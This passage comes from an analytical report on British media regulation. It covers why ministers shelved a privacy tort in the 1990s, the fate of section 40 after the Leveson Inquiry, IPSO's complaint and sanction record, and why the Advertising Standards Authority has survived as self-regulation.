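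They rejected the tort for lack of public consensus, although 59 of the 124 consultation responses supported it, 32 opposed it and 33 took no clear view. Lawyers, judges and academics sent 40% of the responses, so the figures were a poor guide to public opinion, but they do not show strong resistance.

In later evidence to the Leveson Inquiry, ministers gave reasons for not legislating that the official paper had left out. Major recalled a shrinking majority, a Cabinet with no agreed view, and more urgent business, including Britain's forced exit from the European exchange rate system in September 1992. He also feared that a hostile press would attack the government's other policies. Stephen Dorrell, who prepared the response before Virginia Bottomley took over and published it, said that the government had "argued itself to a standstill". Harker and colleagues also describe a tactical worry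 that passing the privacy tort would use up the government's last credible threat, since nobody still believed the threat of statutory regulation.

The industry had also made it easier for the government to wait by making Lord Wakeham chairman of the Commission in January 1995. Wakeham was a former Conservative Cabinet minister who had chaired the Cabinet sub-committee that weakened the draft proposals. Major told the Inquiry that the appointment changed opinion in his party, because doubtful MPs could now say that one of their own was in charge and deserved time.

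In the 1995 paper, the government still asked for a compensation fund paid for by the industry, outside members on the committee that wrote the code, and a hotline for warning editors before publication. It promised to keep "a close watch". But ministers had just ruled out a tribunal and shelved the offences and the tort, so they had little left to threaten the press with. The last chance given to the press in 1990 had lapsed, and the press still had not done all that the government thought necessary.

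### What improved, and for how long

The years of threat did produce changes. Between 1993 and 1995 the Commission gained a majority of members from outside the press and the right to approve changes to the editors' code. The code's rules became tighter on bugging, long-lens photography, and reports whose separate details could together identify a child in a sexual abuse case. The Commission opened a helpline and appointed one of its members, Robert Pinker, to investigate urgent privacy cases, even when nobody had complained. Publishers also began writing the code into employment contracts, so that a serious breach could lead to dismissal.

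Major later called these changes "relatively trivial". Harker and colleagues are more generous, crediting the government with winning a series of concessions by keeping legislation in reserve for as long as the threat was credible. But they concede that by 1995 the unused threat probably did more harm than good, because it had shown that the government could not act.

A scandal may have prompted some of these changes. In November 1993 the *Sunday Mirror* printed pictures of the Princess of Wales working out at a private gym. When McGregor rebuked it, the paper withdrew from the Commission, then returned. Brooke told the Leveson Inquiry that the episode had a powerful and immediate effect on an industry that had been resisting change. The announcements on employment contracts and on Pinker both came within the next ten or eleven weeks, although the political threat also remained.

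The best evidence that press conduct changed comes from the period after Princess Diana's death in 1997, when government policy was to strengthen self-regulation rather than replace it. From January 1998 the Commission applied stricter rules on privacy and children. The Leveson Inquiry considered this the most comprehensive set of reforms the Commission ever made. Lord Smith, the minister responsible at the time, told the Inquiry that press behaviour changed noticeably for two or three years, especially in intrusive photography and the treatment of the young princes and other children, but then slipped badly.

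According to Smith, Wakeham had privately asked him to keep up the outside pressure because it helped Wakeham, as chairman, get more from editors and proprietors. The episode supports the theory that reversible improvements fade when pressure does, though the evidence for it comes from the recollections of people involved. It also suggests that public anger can change newspapers' behaviour, at least for a while, even when no bill is being prepared.

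### Phone hacking

The failure that ended the Commission was phone hacking, in which journalists and investigators working for newspapers listened to other people's voicemail. The code had restricted eavesdropping and phone bugging since the reforms of the 1990s, and interception was already a crime. Police stopped their investigation in 2006 and later decided against reopening it. The Metropolitan Police accepted at the Leveson Inquiry that they had made those later decisions too quickly and with a "defensive and closed mindset" (Peck 2012, *Leveson Inquiry Week 26*).

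The Commission's defenders can fairly say that a complaints body could not be expected to solve a crime that detectives had dropped. The Commission argued that it had never been a proper regulator, but successive governments had accepted it as the alternative to one. Mellor told the Leveson Inquiry that the Commission had 15 employees and a budget of £1.9 million, figures he had from a former chairman, and that a major newspaper publisher had stayed outside it for two years. He was not a neutral witness, since newspapers had helped to end his career, but by then few people were defending the Commission's resources or coverage.

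*Guardian* reporting exposed the extent of the hacking. Mellor thought the treatment of murder victims and their families turned public opinion in a way that stories about politicians and celebrities had not. In July 2011, the Prime Minister announced the panel of experts who would assist a two-part judicial inquiry (Hansard, 2011). The industry later replaced the Commission with the Independent Press Standards Organisation.

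Lord Justice Leveson wrote in 2012 that his inquiry was "the seventh time in less than 70 years" that an inquiry had addressed the same issues, and that nobody could sensibly contemplate an eighth. His count covers the government-commissioned reports of 1949, 1962, 1972, 1977, 1990 and 1993, and his own. Harker and colleagues object that most of the earlier inquiries began with other concerns. Leveson's was the third that a government set up mainly to deal with press behaviour, and all three began within 22 years.

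## What came of the press backstop passed after the Leveson Inquiry?

After the Leveson Inquiry, Parliament passed a law to give newspapers a financial reason to join an independently checked regulator. Ministers never brought its main provision, section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Nearly all large publishers stayed outside the new system. They replaced the Press Complaints Commission with a body that has more formal powers, but by May 2026 it had never used the strongest of them.

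### A voluntary system with a price for staying out

Lord Justice Leveson reported on 29 November 2012. He wanted the industry to set up and pay for its own regulator, with voluntary membership. A separate public body would check that the regulator was good enough. Publishers that joined would get advantages in court, and those that refused would risk higher legal costs.

Earlier inquiries had mostly relied on warnings that Parliament would act later. *Credible Threats?* (2012), from the LSE Media Policy Project, gave two reasons why such warnings fail with newspapers. First, newspapers do not share an interest in public trust as advertisers do, because intruding on people's privacy sells copies. Second, a threat to legislate is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring accusations of attacking press freedom. Leveson's incentives were supposed to avoid the second problem by working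 through the courts, without a new political decision each time.

The government created the checking body by Royal Charter, a formal document from the Crown, instead of by statute. The UK Government's *Information note on draft Royal Charter* (2013) explained that courts would need a permanent recognition process to rely on in cases against the press. Campaigners and publishers both disliked the result. The New Statesman (2013) complained that the first draft gave editors almost everything they had asked for. Publishers petitioned for a rival charter, which a committee of the Privy Council declined to recommend, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Note Final Draft Royal Charter* (2013).

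The three main parties then made late changes to the Charter. One let local and regional publishers opt out of a regulator's arbitration scheme if it caused them serious financial harm (Inforrm, *Cross party Royal Charter final version published*, 2013). The Crown granted the Charter in October 2013.

The Charter set up the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a press regulator meets 29 criteria on independence, impartiality, secure funding, standards, transparency and complaint handling. The Panel does not regulate newspapers or rule on stories itself.

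The 2013 Act gave publishers two incentives to join a recognised regulator. The first concerned exemplary damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant. Publishers outside a recognised regulator risked paying them in the worst cases, while members were generally protected. *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation*, by Street, Harker and Cross, dates this protection to the Conservative government elected in 2015. The second incentive, section 40, concerned legal costs and mattered more because costs arise in every case.

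### Who would have paid under section 40?

In English courts the loser usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* would have changed this for claims over news stories, such as libel and privacy cases. If the publisher belonged to a recognised regulator, the court could not normally order it to pay the claimant's costs. If the publisher could reasonably have joined one but had not, the court would normally have to order it to pay the claimant's costs, whoever won.

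Suppose a businesswoman sues a newspaper for libel over a story that turns out to be true. Each side spends £500,000, which is the newspaper industry's own figure for a straightforward libel trial. For simplicity, suppose that a court ordering one side to pay the other's costs orders it to pay all of them. The newspaper's total bill for legal costs, before any damages, would be:

| | Newspaper wins | Newspaper loses |
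|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | £0 | £1 million |
| Section 40, newspaper in a recognised regulator | £0 | £500,000 |
| Section 40, newspaper outside one | £1 million | £1 million |

The newspaper in this example wins, so it would pay nothing under the ordinary rule but £1 million under section 40 if it were outside a recognised regulator. If it had lost, it would have paid both sides' costs with or without section 40. The section would therefore have penalised publishers outside a recognised regulator only when they won, and benefited members only when they lost.

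The court could make a different order if the regulator's arbitration scheme could not have resolved the dispute, or if another order was "just and equitable in all the circumstances". A judge might well have used the second exception to protect a newspaper that had defeated a hopeless claim. But no court ever had to interpret those words, so nobody knows how often newspapers would have avoided paying.

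### The boycott and the repeal

Most large publishers set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which began work in September 2014. It enforces an editors' code through contracts with its members. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Independent and the Evening Standard handle complaints themselves. IPSO did not obtain recognition under the Charter, and a House of Lords committee concluded in 2015 that its arrangements did not meet all the criteria. The Press Recognition Panel still held that view in its *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

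Under the Act, the costs rule in section 40 could not apply until the Panel had recognised at least one regulator, even if ministers commenced it. In October 2016 the Panel recognised Impress, a regulator for mostly small publishers, so section 40 then needed only ministers to commence it. The newspapers' trade body, the News Media Association, challenged the decision in court, but the recognition stood. No national newspaper joined Impress.

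In 2016 ministers consulted the public on whether to bring Section 40 into force. The News Media Association's *Time to Repeal Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013* (2024) reports that 79% of direct responses favoured full repeal and 7% favoured bringing it into force. These figures are a poor guide to public opinion because people chose whether to respond. In 2012 YouGov found that 58% of those it surveyed supported Leveson's recommendations.

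In March 2018 the government announced that it would not commence section 40 and would seek its repeal. It also cancelled the second part of the Leveson Inquiry, on relations between newspapers and the police. Ministers cannot lawfully decide never to commence a provision, so ending the threat permanently required another Act. The Conservatives promised repeal in their 2017 manifesto and again in 2019, but Parliament did not pass it until the *Media Act 2024*, which became law on 24 May, shortly before a general election. The repeal took effect that July, after eleven years in which section 40 was never used to decide who paid the costs of a case.

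### The case against section 40

Publishers mainly objected that a newspaper could print a true story, act lawfully, win in court and still have to pay both sides' legal costs. This describes the basic rule accurately but leaves out the exceptions. The News Media Association argued that fear of these costs would discourage investigative reporting. It also expected the rule to attract lawsuits from rich and powerful people who wanted to silence critics, since suing would cost them little.

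Supporters of section 40 replied that a newspaper could protect itself by joining a recognised regulator. The association answered that such lawsuits often target individual journalists, whom a publisher's membership might not protect, and that its members refused to join on principle. It considered any reward for joining a state-backed regulator incompatible with a free press, and said the arrangement was in effect state licensing.

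Guy Black, a Conservative peer who once ran the Press Complaints Commission, told the House of Lords that section 40 was the first such threat to the press since 1695, when government licensing of printing ended in England. The comparison is overstated, because no newspaper needed recognition to publish. But making it much more expensive for a business to operate outside an approved scheme does put pressure on it to join, and Leveson had wanted membership to remain voluntary. The association also complained that Parliament had passed section 40 without consultation or proper scrutiny.

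A related fear was that governments would gradually tighten the criteria. Oxford University Press, in online material for a media law textbook, gives the example of a government empowering the recognition body to insist on stricter rules and harsher penalties. The *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* (2013) provided some protection, because changing it required a two-thirds vote in each House of Parliament. Supporters argued that outside recognition was needed to stop publishers from controlling a regulator they paid for.

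Free-expression groups as well as newspaper owners raised concerns, which makes it harder to dismiss the objections as the industry protecting itself. In *UK: Draft Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press*, ARTICLE 19 wanted the government to explain why the Charter was the least restrictive option, and thought it specified the regulator's structure in too much detail. Reporters Without Borders and English PEN asked the Prime Minister in 2018 to repeal section 40.

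Finally, publishers argued that the law had become unnecessary. Existing law already covered libel, harassment, data protection and phone hacking, and IPSO could fine members up to £1 million. Ministers also made the IPSO argument while the Media Bill was going through Parliament, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *New report* (2024). The Panel replied that IPSO still did not provide the independent regulation the public had been promised.

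### Would section 40 have ruined newspapers?

The government's public case relied partly on cost. On 14 March 2018 the Culture Secretary, Matt Hancock, told a Commons committee that the evidence on financial pressure, especially for local papers, "was clear". Two weeks later he wrote to the committee's chair that any estimate would need too many caveats to be a robust basis for the decision on its own.

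The estimate did not become public until November 2024, six months after the Media Act. Whitmey describes in *Conservative Government’s claim that section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act* how he obtained it through a freedom of information request, which the department refused until the Information Commissioner ordered disclosure. He supports press reform, but he quotes the official email at length.

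The email, from September 2016, estimated that full commencement would add £12 million to £40 million to the press's legal costs. The official who sent it warned against relying too much on the figures and said they should not be the main factor in the decision. Average legal costs and the likely increase in lawsuits were especially uncertain. According to Whitmey, the calculation also assumed that most publishers would stay outside a recognised regulator and that judges would not use their discretion to spare them.

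The News Media Association's estimate was much higher, at about £100 million a year, £52 million for national newspapers and £48 million for local and regional ones. The local figure assumed that one in ten general complaints would become a legal claim. The association had an interest in a high estimate, and nobody could test the assumption because the rule never took effect.

The association describes its members as a £4 billion sector. If that is annual revenue, the official estimate comes to between 0.3% and 1% of it, and the industry's own estimate to 2.5%. Neither suggests that section 40 would have ruined the press as a whole. But it could still have seriously harmed small publishers, because the cost of a single trial could put one out of business even if it won. The evidence supports a real risk to some local titles, mainly those that refused to join, but not Hancock's description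 of it as clear.

Ministers could also have brought into force only the half of section 40 that protected members of a recognised regulator. The same email put the benefit to the press at only about £800,000 to £1.6 million, even if 20% of publishers joined one. In January 2024 the News Media Association opposed an amendment to the Media Bill that would have kept that half, and the Act repealed the whole section.

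### Press power and other explanations

Street and colleagues considered two explanations for the fate of Leveson's proposals. One is that governments set up inquiries to make a difficult subject go away, and the other is that the press is powerful enough to resist change and intimidate politicians. They conclude that press power matters at least as much as the weaknesses of inquiries.

Street and colleagues cite John Major's and Tony Blair's testimony to Leveson that they had feared antagonising the press. Several newspapers also formed the Free Speech Network to campaign against Leveson's proposals. Neither Labour nor the Conservatives mentioned press regulation in their 2024 manifestos, although cases of intrusion had continued. Twenty-two private members' bills on the press between 1952 and 2008 had no direct effect on regulation, though some prompted inquiries or concessions. Street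 and colleagues point out that inquiries on other subjects, such as copyright, have led to substantial reform.

This argument is persuasive about the general pattern but harder to prove for the 2018 decision. Major and Blair were describing their own time in office, and some Conservative ministers probably opposed section 40 because they agreed with the press-freedom case. The decision alone does not show whether ministers feared the newspapers or agreed with them. Newspapers also did not always get their way, since the government rejected their charter in 2013 and Parliament passed section 40 despite their opposition.

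Weak follow-up may also have contributed. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that Parliament has no routine procedure for checking whether governments carry out inquiries' recommendations. That made it easier for ministers to leave section 40 unused, but it does not explain why they later repealed it.

### What IPSO has done

The Panel reviewed IPSO's record in May 2026, in the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process*. Its figures for complaints were:

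| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected or assessed | 7,876 | 6,524 | 6,284 |
| Investigated, excluding duplicates in 2025 | 364 | 307 | 364 |
| Upheld | 52 | 43 | 53 |
| Upheld, as a share of the first row | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Upheld, as a share of those investigated | 14% | 14% | 15% |

IPSO presents the results very differently, reporting that 68% of its investigations in 2025 ended favourably for the complainant. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* breaks down the figure. IPSO investigated 555 complaints, but 191 concerned articles on which it was already handling a lead complaint. Of the other 364, it upheld 53 and rejected 62, publishers settled 193, and complainants dropped 56. The upheld and settled complaints make up 68% of the 364.

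Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but neither measures how newspapers behave. The 68% excludes thousands of complaints that IPSO never investigated and includes every settlement as a good result. Sparkes and Chivers (2026), who work for Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for tougher press regulation, argue in *Untrusted and unaccountable* that some people settle because the process wears them down.

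The Panel's figure of under 1% is also misleading on its own, because the total depends on how many people complain about the same story. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* notes that IPSO received more than 25,000 complaints in 2022 about a single Sun column on the Duchess of Sussex. It found against the newspaper, but that counted as very few upheld complaints. Of 6,217 complaints IPSO closed without investigation in 2024, it judged that 3,840 raised no possible breach of the code.

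IPSO ruled against publishers in nearly half of the complaints it decided in 2025, upholding 53 and rejecting 62. One of its rulings was against the Sun, whose reporter told the parents of a British aid worker about a fatal airstrike in Gaza while seeking comment at their home.

IPSO also runs a 24-hour helpline and warns newspapers when someone does not want to be contacted. It issued 538 of these notices in its first ten years, and in 2024 it upheld no complaints about a newspaper contacting someone after a notice had gone out. In a 2023 review, the former senior civil servant Sir Bill Jeffrey found that IPSO had influenced the industry for the better. In 2018, University of Sheffield research commissioned by IPSO found that IPSO's members had become better at handling complaints and correcting errors.

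The record on sanctions is stronger evidence against IPSO than the complaint percentages, because it does not depend on how many people complained. By May 2026 IPSO had never fined anyone or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for looking into a publisher's conduct as a whole. Sparkes and Chivers say an investigation requires breaches that are both serious and systemic, while Press Gazette says either is enough.

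IPSO seems to prefer persuasion. It worked with the Jewish Chronicle in 2025 after concerns about a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza, and was satisfied by the paper's apology and removal of the articles. That may have been sensible in this case, but a power to fine that IPSO has not used in more than a decade probably does little to deter newspapers from breaking the rules.

### What the unused power achieved

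IPSO is stronger than the Press Complaints Commission in several respects, including its contracts, its power to fine and its arbitration scheme. Publishers created it within two years of Leveson's report, while section 40 was still a threat. The threat probably contributed, but phone hacking had made the old Commission impossible to defend, so publishers would have needed to replace it anyway.

The clearest change under threat was in arbitration, which lets people settle claims cheaply without going to court and which section 40 was designed to encourage. IPSO began a pilot scheme in July 2016, when ministers could still have brought the section into force. IPSO made arbitration compulsory for national newspapers in August 2018, five months after ministers had said they would not bring section 40 into force. The section remained on the statute book, where a different government could have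 used it, so the 2018 change is only weak evidence that the industry would have improved without a threat.

Section 40 was meant mainly to bring large publishers into a recognised regulator, but they never joined one and the section never came into force. By the test used for the other British cases, the threat therefore lapsed. Publishers did enough to make the law look unnecessary, and ministers then cited IPSO's existence as a reason for repeal. This matches the theory that firms under threat do just enough to remove the political case for a law.

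The small publishers that joined Impress took on the obligations of belonging to a recognised regulator but never received the protection on costs that Parliament had offered them. Lord Faulks, then IPSO's chairman, welcomed the repeal because it removed "an important legal uncertainty". His remark is some evidence that larger publishers had taken the threat seriously, even after the government disowned it.

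Complaint figures show no obvious deterioration since the repeal, but they are a poor measure of conduct and cover little more than a year. Publishers agreed in September 2024 to fund IPSO for five more years. The Press Recognition Panel also continues to operate, and in October 2026 it asked for evidence on how effective press regulation is (*PRP launches Call for Information*, 2026).

Political pressure over press regulation has returned. In December 2025 thirty people, including Gerry McCann, whose daughter Madeleine disappeared in 2007, asked the government for regulation along Leveson's lines (Street, Harker and Cross, *Why Have the Leveson Inquiry’s Recommendations not Been Implemented in Full?*). In August 2026 Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor, died after three weeks of intensive newspaper coverage of allegations against him. More than 50 MPs and peers asked IPSO to investigate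 the coverage (Barber, 2026, *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate*).

A poll for Good Law Project's *Jason Arday* (2026) found that 54% of adults favoured stronger independent regulation, though the group was campaigning on the case. When asked in September whether she would support press regulation, the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, replied that the government was "not neutral" on protecting the public, which is not a promise to legislate (Taylor, 2026, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*).

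## Why has advertising self-regulation lasted?

Newspapers have gone through three regulators since 1953, while the advertising industry still has the one it created in 1962. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on whether advertisements break a code that the industry writes. It cannot fine anyone, yet most advertisers that lose a case change or drop the advertisement, and no government has replaced the ASA. One reason it has lasted is that public authorities with legal powers now back most of its work, which makes much of that work co-regulation.

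### How the backstops arrived

Television advertisements have had statutory rules since commercial broadcasting began in 1955. Poster, cinema and press advertisements had no such rules, and by the early 1960s disputes about misleading advertisements had reached ministers. In 1961, before the government acted, the industry formed the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), whose members represent advertisers, agencies and media owners, and published a code. A year later it set up the ASA to apply the code. The Molony Committee, which reviewed consumer protection for the government and reported in 1962, accepted this voluntary system on condition that it kept up its quality and stayed independent.

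In the mid-1970s ministers threatened to legislate unless the industry strengthened the system. The industry responded with a voluntary levy on advertising, which gave the ASA a regular income. The usual rate is 0.1% of spending on space or airtime, so a £1 million campaign contributes £1,000. The levy has lasted even though advertisers could have stopped paying once ministers lost interest, probably because the charge on each booking is too small to be worth resisting.

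The Control of Misleading Advertisements Regulations 1988, which implemented a European directive, created the first legal power dedicated to misleading advertisements outside broadcasting. They let the Office of Fair Trading, then the consumer regulator, ask a court to stop a misleading advertisement. The ASA could now refer advertisers that ignored it to the Office, but rarely did. Hansard's *HC Deb 20 June 2000 vol 352 c144W* (2000) records three referrals in just over three years.

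By 2000 four bodies were regulating advertisements, and the industry proposed a single place for complaints. In 2004 Ofcom contracted out the regulation of television and radio advertisements to the ASA. Ofcom kept its statutory powers, including the power to decide when broadcasters may show certain advertisements. A broadcaster's licence requires it to follow the ASA's rulings, and Ofcom can fine a station that refuses or take away its licence.

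The ASA began regulating advertising on video-on-demand services in 2010. In 2011 it extended its remit to companies' claims on their own websites and social media accounts (ASA, *Annual Report 2022*). In 2013 Trading Standards, the council services that enforce consumer law, replaced the Office of Fair Trading as the backstop for misleading non-broadcast advertisements. Camden's service did the work at first (ASA, *Compliance update*), and Buckinghamshire and Surrey Trading Standards took over in January 2019 (ASA, *Case handling principles*).

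### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a customer finds a website selling a device that supposedly destroys viruses, and complains to the ASA.

1. **Receipt.** Complaining is free, and one complaint is enough, because the ASA judges the advertisement against the code and not by the number of objections. Staff first decide whether there is anything to investigate. The target for closing a case at this stage is 10 to 20 working days.
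2. **Informal investigation.** If the problem is clear and the seller agrees to remove the claim, the case can end there, with a target of 25 or 35 days. The ASA does not publish the details.
3. **Formal investigation.** If the seller disputes the complaint, the ASA asks for evidence that the device works. The ASA Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, then decides. The ASA publishes the ruling, and an independent reviewer can examine it. The target is 60 or 115 days.
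4. **Refusal of space.** If the seller ignores the ruling, CAP can ask media owners to refuse its advertisements or insist on checking future ones before publication. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025) adds that the ASA works with search engines to restrict paid advertisements and with social media platforms to block access to posts.
5. **Referral.** If none of this works, the ASA can send the case to Trading Standards, which makes its own decision about whether to act.

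According to the ASA's *Case Handling Principles*, Trading Standards next contacts the seller directly or applies to have the website suspended. To do more, it usually has to apply to National Trading Standards, which funds the work, for extra money. Officers can ask the seller to sign a binding undertaking, which the ASA then monitors, and they can also prosecute, as a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* confirms. Their powers come mainly from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and do not cover every breach of the code, so a merely offensive advertisement would not normally qualify.

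The ASA refers few advertisers to Trading Standards. In 2019 it referred nine, while 62 sanctions led advertisers to comply, according to its *Annual Report 2019*.

### What the annual figures leave out

The ASA's *2025 complaints and cases in context* gives these results for the year:

| How the ASA dealt with it | Complaints | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| No further investigation | 36,378 | 22,220 |
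| Informal investigation | 3,141 | 2,794 |
| Formal investigation | 600 | 383 |
| Total | 40,119 | 25,397 |

The ASA formally investigated 383 advertisements. It upheld complaints about 279 at least in part and rejected complaints about 30, and the other 74 cases were withdrawn. Companies changed or removed 22,383 advertisements in 2025 as a result of the ASA's work, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. National Trading Standards' *Annual Report 2025-2026* records eight new referrals and two closed ones for the year to March 2026. The subjects included essay mills, fake driving licences, a tax avoidance scheme and a device that its seller claimed could destroy viruses.

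None of these numbers measures how many advertisements obey the code. Complaints depend on what annoys people. In 2025, complaints about television advertisements rose 22%, while the number of advertisements complained about fell 4%.

The number of advertisements changed each year depends on which ones the ASA checks. The ASA's *Annual Report 2024* attributes 94% of that year's 33,903 changed advertisements to its own monitoring. The total then fell by 34% in a year when the monitoring software scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements. Advertisers may have behaved better, or the ASA may have chosen different targets. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* lists only 399 changed advertisements outside prescription-only medicines. That figure must leave out most complaint cases, since informal investigations alone led to action on 2,728 advertisements, but it suggests that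 the annual total mostly reflects campaigns against advertising for prescription-only medicines.

The number of referrals is just as ambiguous. Eight in a year may mean that nearly everyone complies, or that the ASA refers only the most stubborn offenders.

Samples of advertisements are better evidence of compliance. Early in 2025 the ASA's software collected nearly 6,000 paid online advertisements for alcohol and related products, and 96% appeared to comply. Staff reviewed only those that the software had flagged, so any breach it missed would count as compliance. Among advertisements by social media influencers, only 57% were properly labelled, and 34% had no label. In 2021, 35% were properly labelled, though that study covered Instagram and the later one added TikTok. Compliance therefore varies a great deal between kinds of advertising, and the high rate for alcohol, a heavily scrutinised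 product, does not show how well other advertisements comply.

### Food advertising: a new law with the same regulator

Parliament has overridden the industry's own rule on advertisements for less healthy food. Television restrictions date from 2007. In other media, CAP's rule from 2017 banned advertisements for products high in fat, salt or sugar where under-16s made up more than a quarter of the audience. An advertisement could therefore reach very many children and still comply if enough adults saw it too.

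The Health and Care Act 2022 dropped the audience test for the products it covers. Companies may not pay to advertise an identifiable less healthy product online, and television and on-demand services may not show such advertisements between 5:30am and 9pm. The Act exempts businesses with fewer than 250 employees and brand advertising that does not depict a specific less healthy product.

The restrictions took more than three and a half years to come into force. Ministers moved the start date from January 2023 to January 2024 and then to October 2025. The final delay arose because successive governments had intended to exempt brands, but CAP received legal advice that the Act did not clearly do so. CAP began consulting again on stricter guidance, and ministers then promised to legislate for the exemption and postponed the start once more. The industry agreed to follow the restrictions from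 October 2025, and they took legal effect on 5 January 2026, the date given in Mondaq's *ASA monthly insights August 2025* (2025).

By the test applied to the press, this counts as a law that came into force, but the ASA kept its role. CAP wrote the guidance on how the ASA would interpret the restrictions, and the ASA applies them day to day, with Ofcom as the statutory regulator. CAP's older rules still cover advertisements outside the ban, including those of smaller companies. The industry lost control of the central rule but kept much of its control over how the rule works in practice. It is not yet clear whether children now see fewer of these advertisements, and the ASA plans to monitor them.

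The industry had little reason to solve this problem itself. Misleading advertisements hurt honest advertisers too, but a truthful advertisement for chocolate does not harm rival firms in that way, and a rule that made children want less chocolate would reduce sales across the industry. Ministers also used legislation to tax sugary drinks.

### The case against the ASA

An obvious objection is that the industry funds the body that judges it. The ASA responds that separate boards collect the levy and that lay members outnumber industry members on its Council. Its record in formal cases does not look lenient: in 2025 it upheld complaints about 279 of the 309 advertisements it decided on. This is only partly reassuring, because the ASA also decides which complaints become formal cases.

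The more pressing difficulty is whether the funding will continue. Online advertising makes up around £4 in every £5 of a UK market worth about £46 billion, according to *Online Advertising Taskforce*, by the law firm RPC. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, warned in the 2025 report that the industry, including the platforms, "cannot take for granted their stake in their own regulation". The funding board is reviewing the model.

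Critics also say that the ASA cannot deter anyone without fines. Rulings arrive late, so a company can run a misleading campaign, collect the sales and then agree not to repeat it. Taylor Wessing's *AQ Q3 2025* (2025) found that rulings came an average of 167 days after an advertisement was published. Some of that time passes before anyone complains, so the figure overstates how long the ASA takes. The ASA met its time targets in 89% of formal non-broadcast cases and 75% of broadcast ones, against a goal of 80%. When an MP asked about delays in July 2025, the minister replied that the ASA publishes its procedure and performance, according to Parallel Parliament's *Advertising Standards Authority* (2025).

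The ASA replies that bad publicity and the loss of advertising space hurt more than critics allow. It enforced 96% of its formal decisions in 2025, just below its target of 97%. Before 2022, every cryptocurrency advertisement it checked from the six companies that dominated the market broke the rules. After it sent an enforcement notice to 60 firms, it reported a significant increase in compliance, though it gave no percentage. This is reasonable evidence that a clear demand can change conduct without a fine. The objection about short campaigns still stands, because an advertiser can comply fully with a ruling after the advertisement has had its effect.

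Which?'s *Trading Standards in Crisis* (2025) lists limited resources and expertise among the weaknesses of Trading Standards, the ASA's backstop. Delay can be unfair to advertisers as well as consumers. In a Commons debate, the MP John Glen described a constituent, Dr Burns-Hill, who had repeatedly asked the ASA for a referral to Trading Standards after losing a case in 2012 (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 23rd May 2016*, 2016). The referral came three and a half years after the ruling, and only on the ground of non-compliance. Glen said that once the independent review was over, the only other route was expensive judicial review. The minister answered that the government preferred effective self-regulation wherever possible and thought the system had worked well (Parallel Parliament, *Advertising Standards Authority Debate*, 2016).

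Referral to Trading Standards can work quickly when the law is clear. The ASA says that after it reported a website selling push daggers, Trading Standards uncovered a wider network and took down 14 sites. But sellers of banned weapons were never likely to care about an advertising code, so the case is weak evidence of how ordinary companies respond to the threat of referral.

Online platforms are the newest source of complaint. In 2022 the ASA began a pilot in which Google, Meta, Amazon Ads and others agreed to six principles. The companies promised to publicise the code, support it through their terms and conditions, give the ASA information, and act swiftly against advertisers that persistently refuse to remove a paid advertisement. The ASA planned to make the pilot a permanent framework in 2026. The arrangement is still voluntary. The promise to act against persistent offenders covers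 only paid advertisements, but 84% of the advertisements changed in 2024 were unpaid, mostly claims on companies' own websites and social media accounts.

### Testing the explanations

The usual explanation for the ASA's survival is that advertisers gain from public trust. Its supporters act as if they believe this. In August 2026 media owners and brands donated space for a campaign to make the ASA better known (Advertising Association, *New wave of Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) awareness campaign launches*, 2026). The contrast with newspapers, which can sell copies by intruding on people's privacy, also supports this explanation. But each advertiser can free-ride on public trust by exaggerating its own claims, so the common interest is a much better explanation of why companies pay for a regulator than of why they obey it.

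For most of the ASA's history, media owners made it very hard for advertisers to stay outside the system. Even an advertiser that had not joined anything could have its advertisements refused by a newspaper, poster company or television station. No one had the same power over newspapers, which publish themselves and could stay out of a recognised regulator. The ASA's advantage has shrunk since companies began publishing on their own websites. A small business that makes a false claim on its own site can ignore a refusal of advertising space, though losing its search advertisements or social media account may still hurt.

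The legal backstop cannot fully explain why self-regulation lasted, because it did not exist throughout. Commercial television was under statutory control from the start, but the ASA had no dedicated legal power behind it for misleading advertisements in other media until 1988, 26 years after it was founded. Before then, the refusal of advertising space and the threat of legislation in the 1970s most likely kept the system going.

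Since then, in the years for which figures are available, the ASA has used the backstop at most a handful of times a year. Such rare use is equally consistent with a threat strong enough that it seldom needs carrying out and with a backstop too slow and underfunded for the ASA to rely on. There is better evidence that legal powers matter in broadcasting, where a station risks its licence. Online, where advertisers can publish without anyone's permission, the ASA probably depends more on Trading Standards than it ever did on the Office of Fair Trading, but Trading Standards is weaker than the ASA needs it to be.

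Governments have had their own reasons to keep the ASA. The industry pays for its daily work, although public money pays for the Trading Standards backstop. Replacing the ASA would mean setting up another body to handle some 40,000 complaints a year. The ASA has also been willing to administer rules that the industry did not write, so when Parliament or Ofcom wanted tighter control over broadcast, video-on-demand or food advertising, they could add a legal duty and leave the ASA to administer it.

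## Did voluntary online safety codes work?

Voluntary rules for online companies worked when the police or ministers asked a few firms for something specific and somebody could check the result. British hosting companies now remove most reported child abuse images within a day, and in 2013 Google and Microsoft changed their search engines after four months of pressure. The broader codes for social media had no measurable effect, and Parliament replaced them with the Online Safety Act 2023. The same Act brought in the age checks for pornography that ministers had abandoned in 2019.

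### The Internet Watch Foundation

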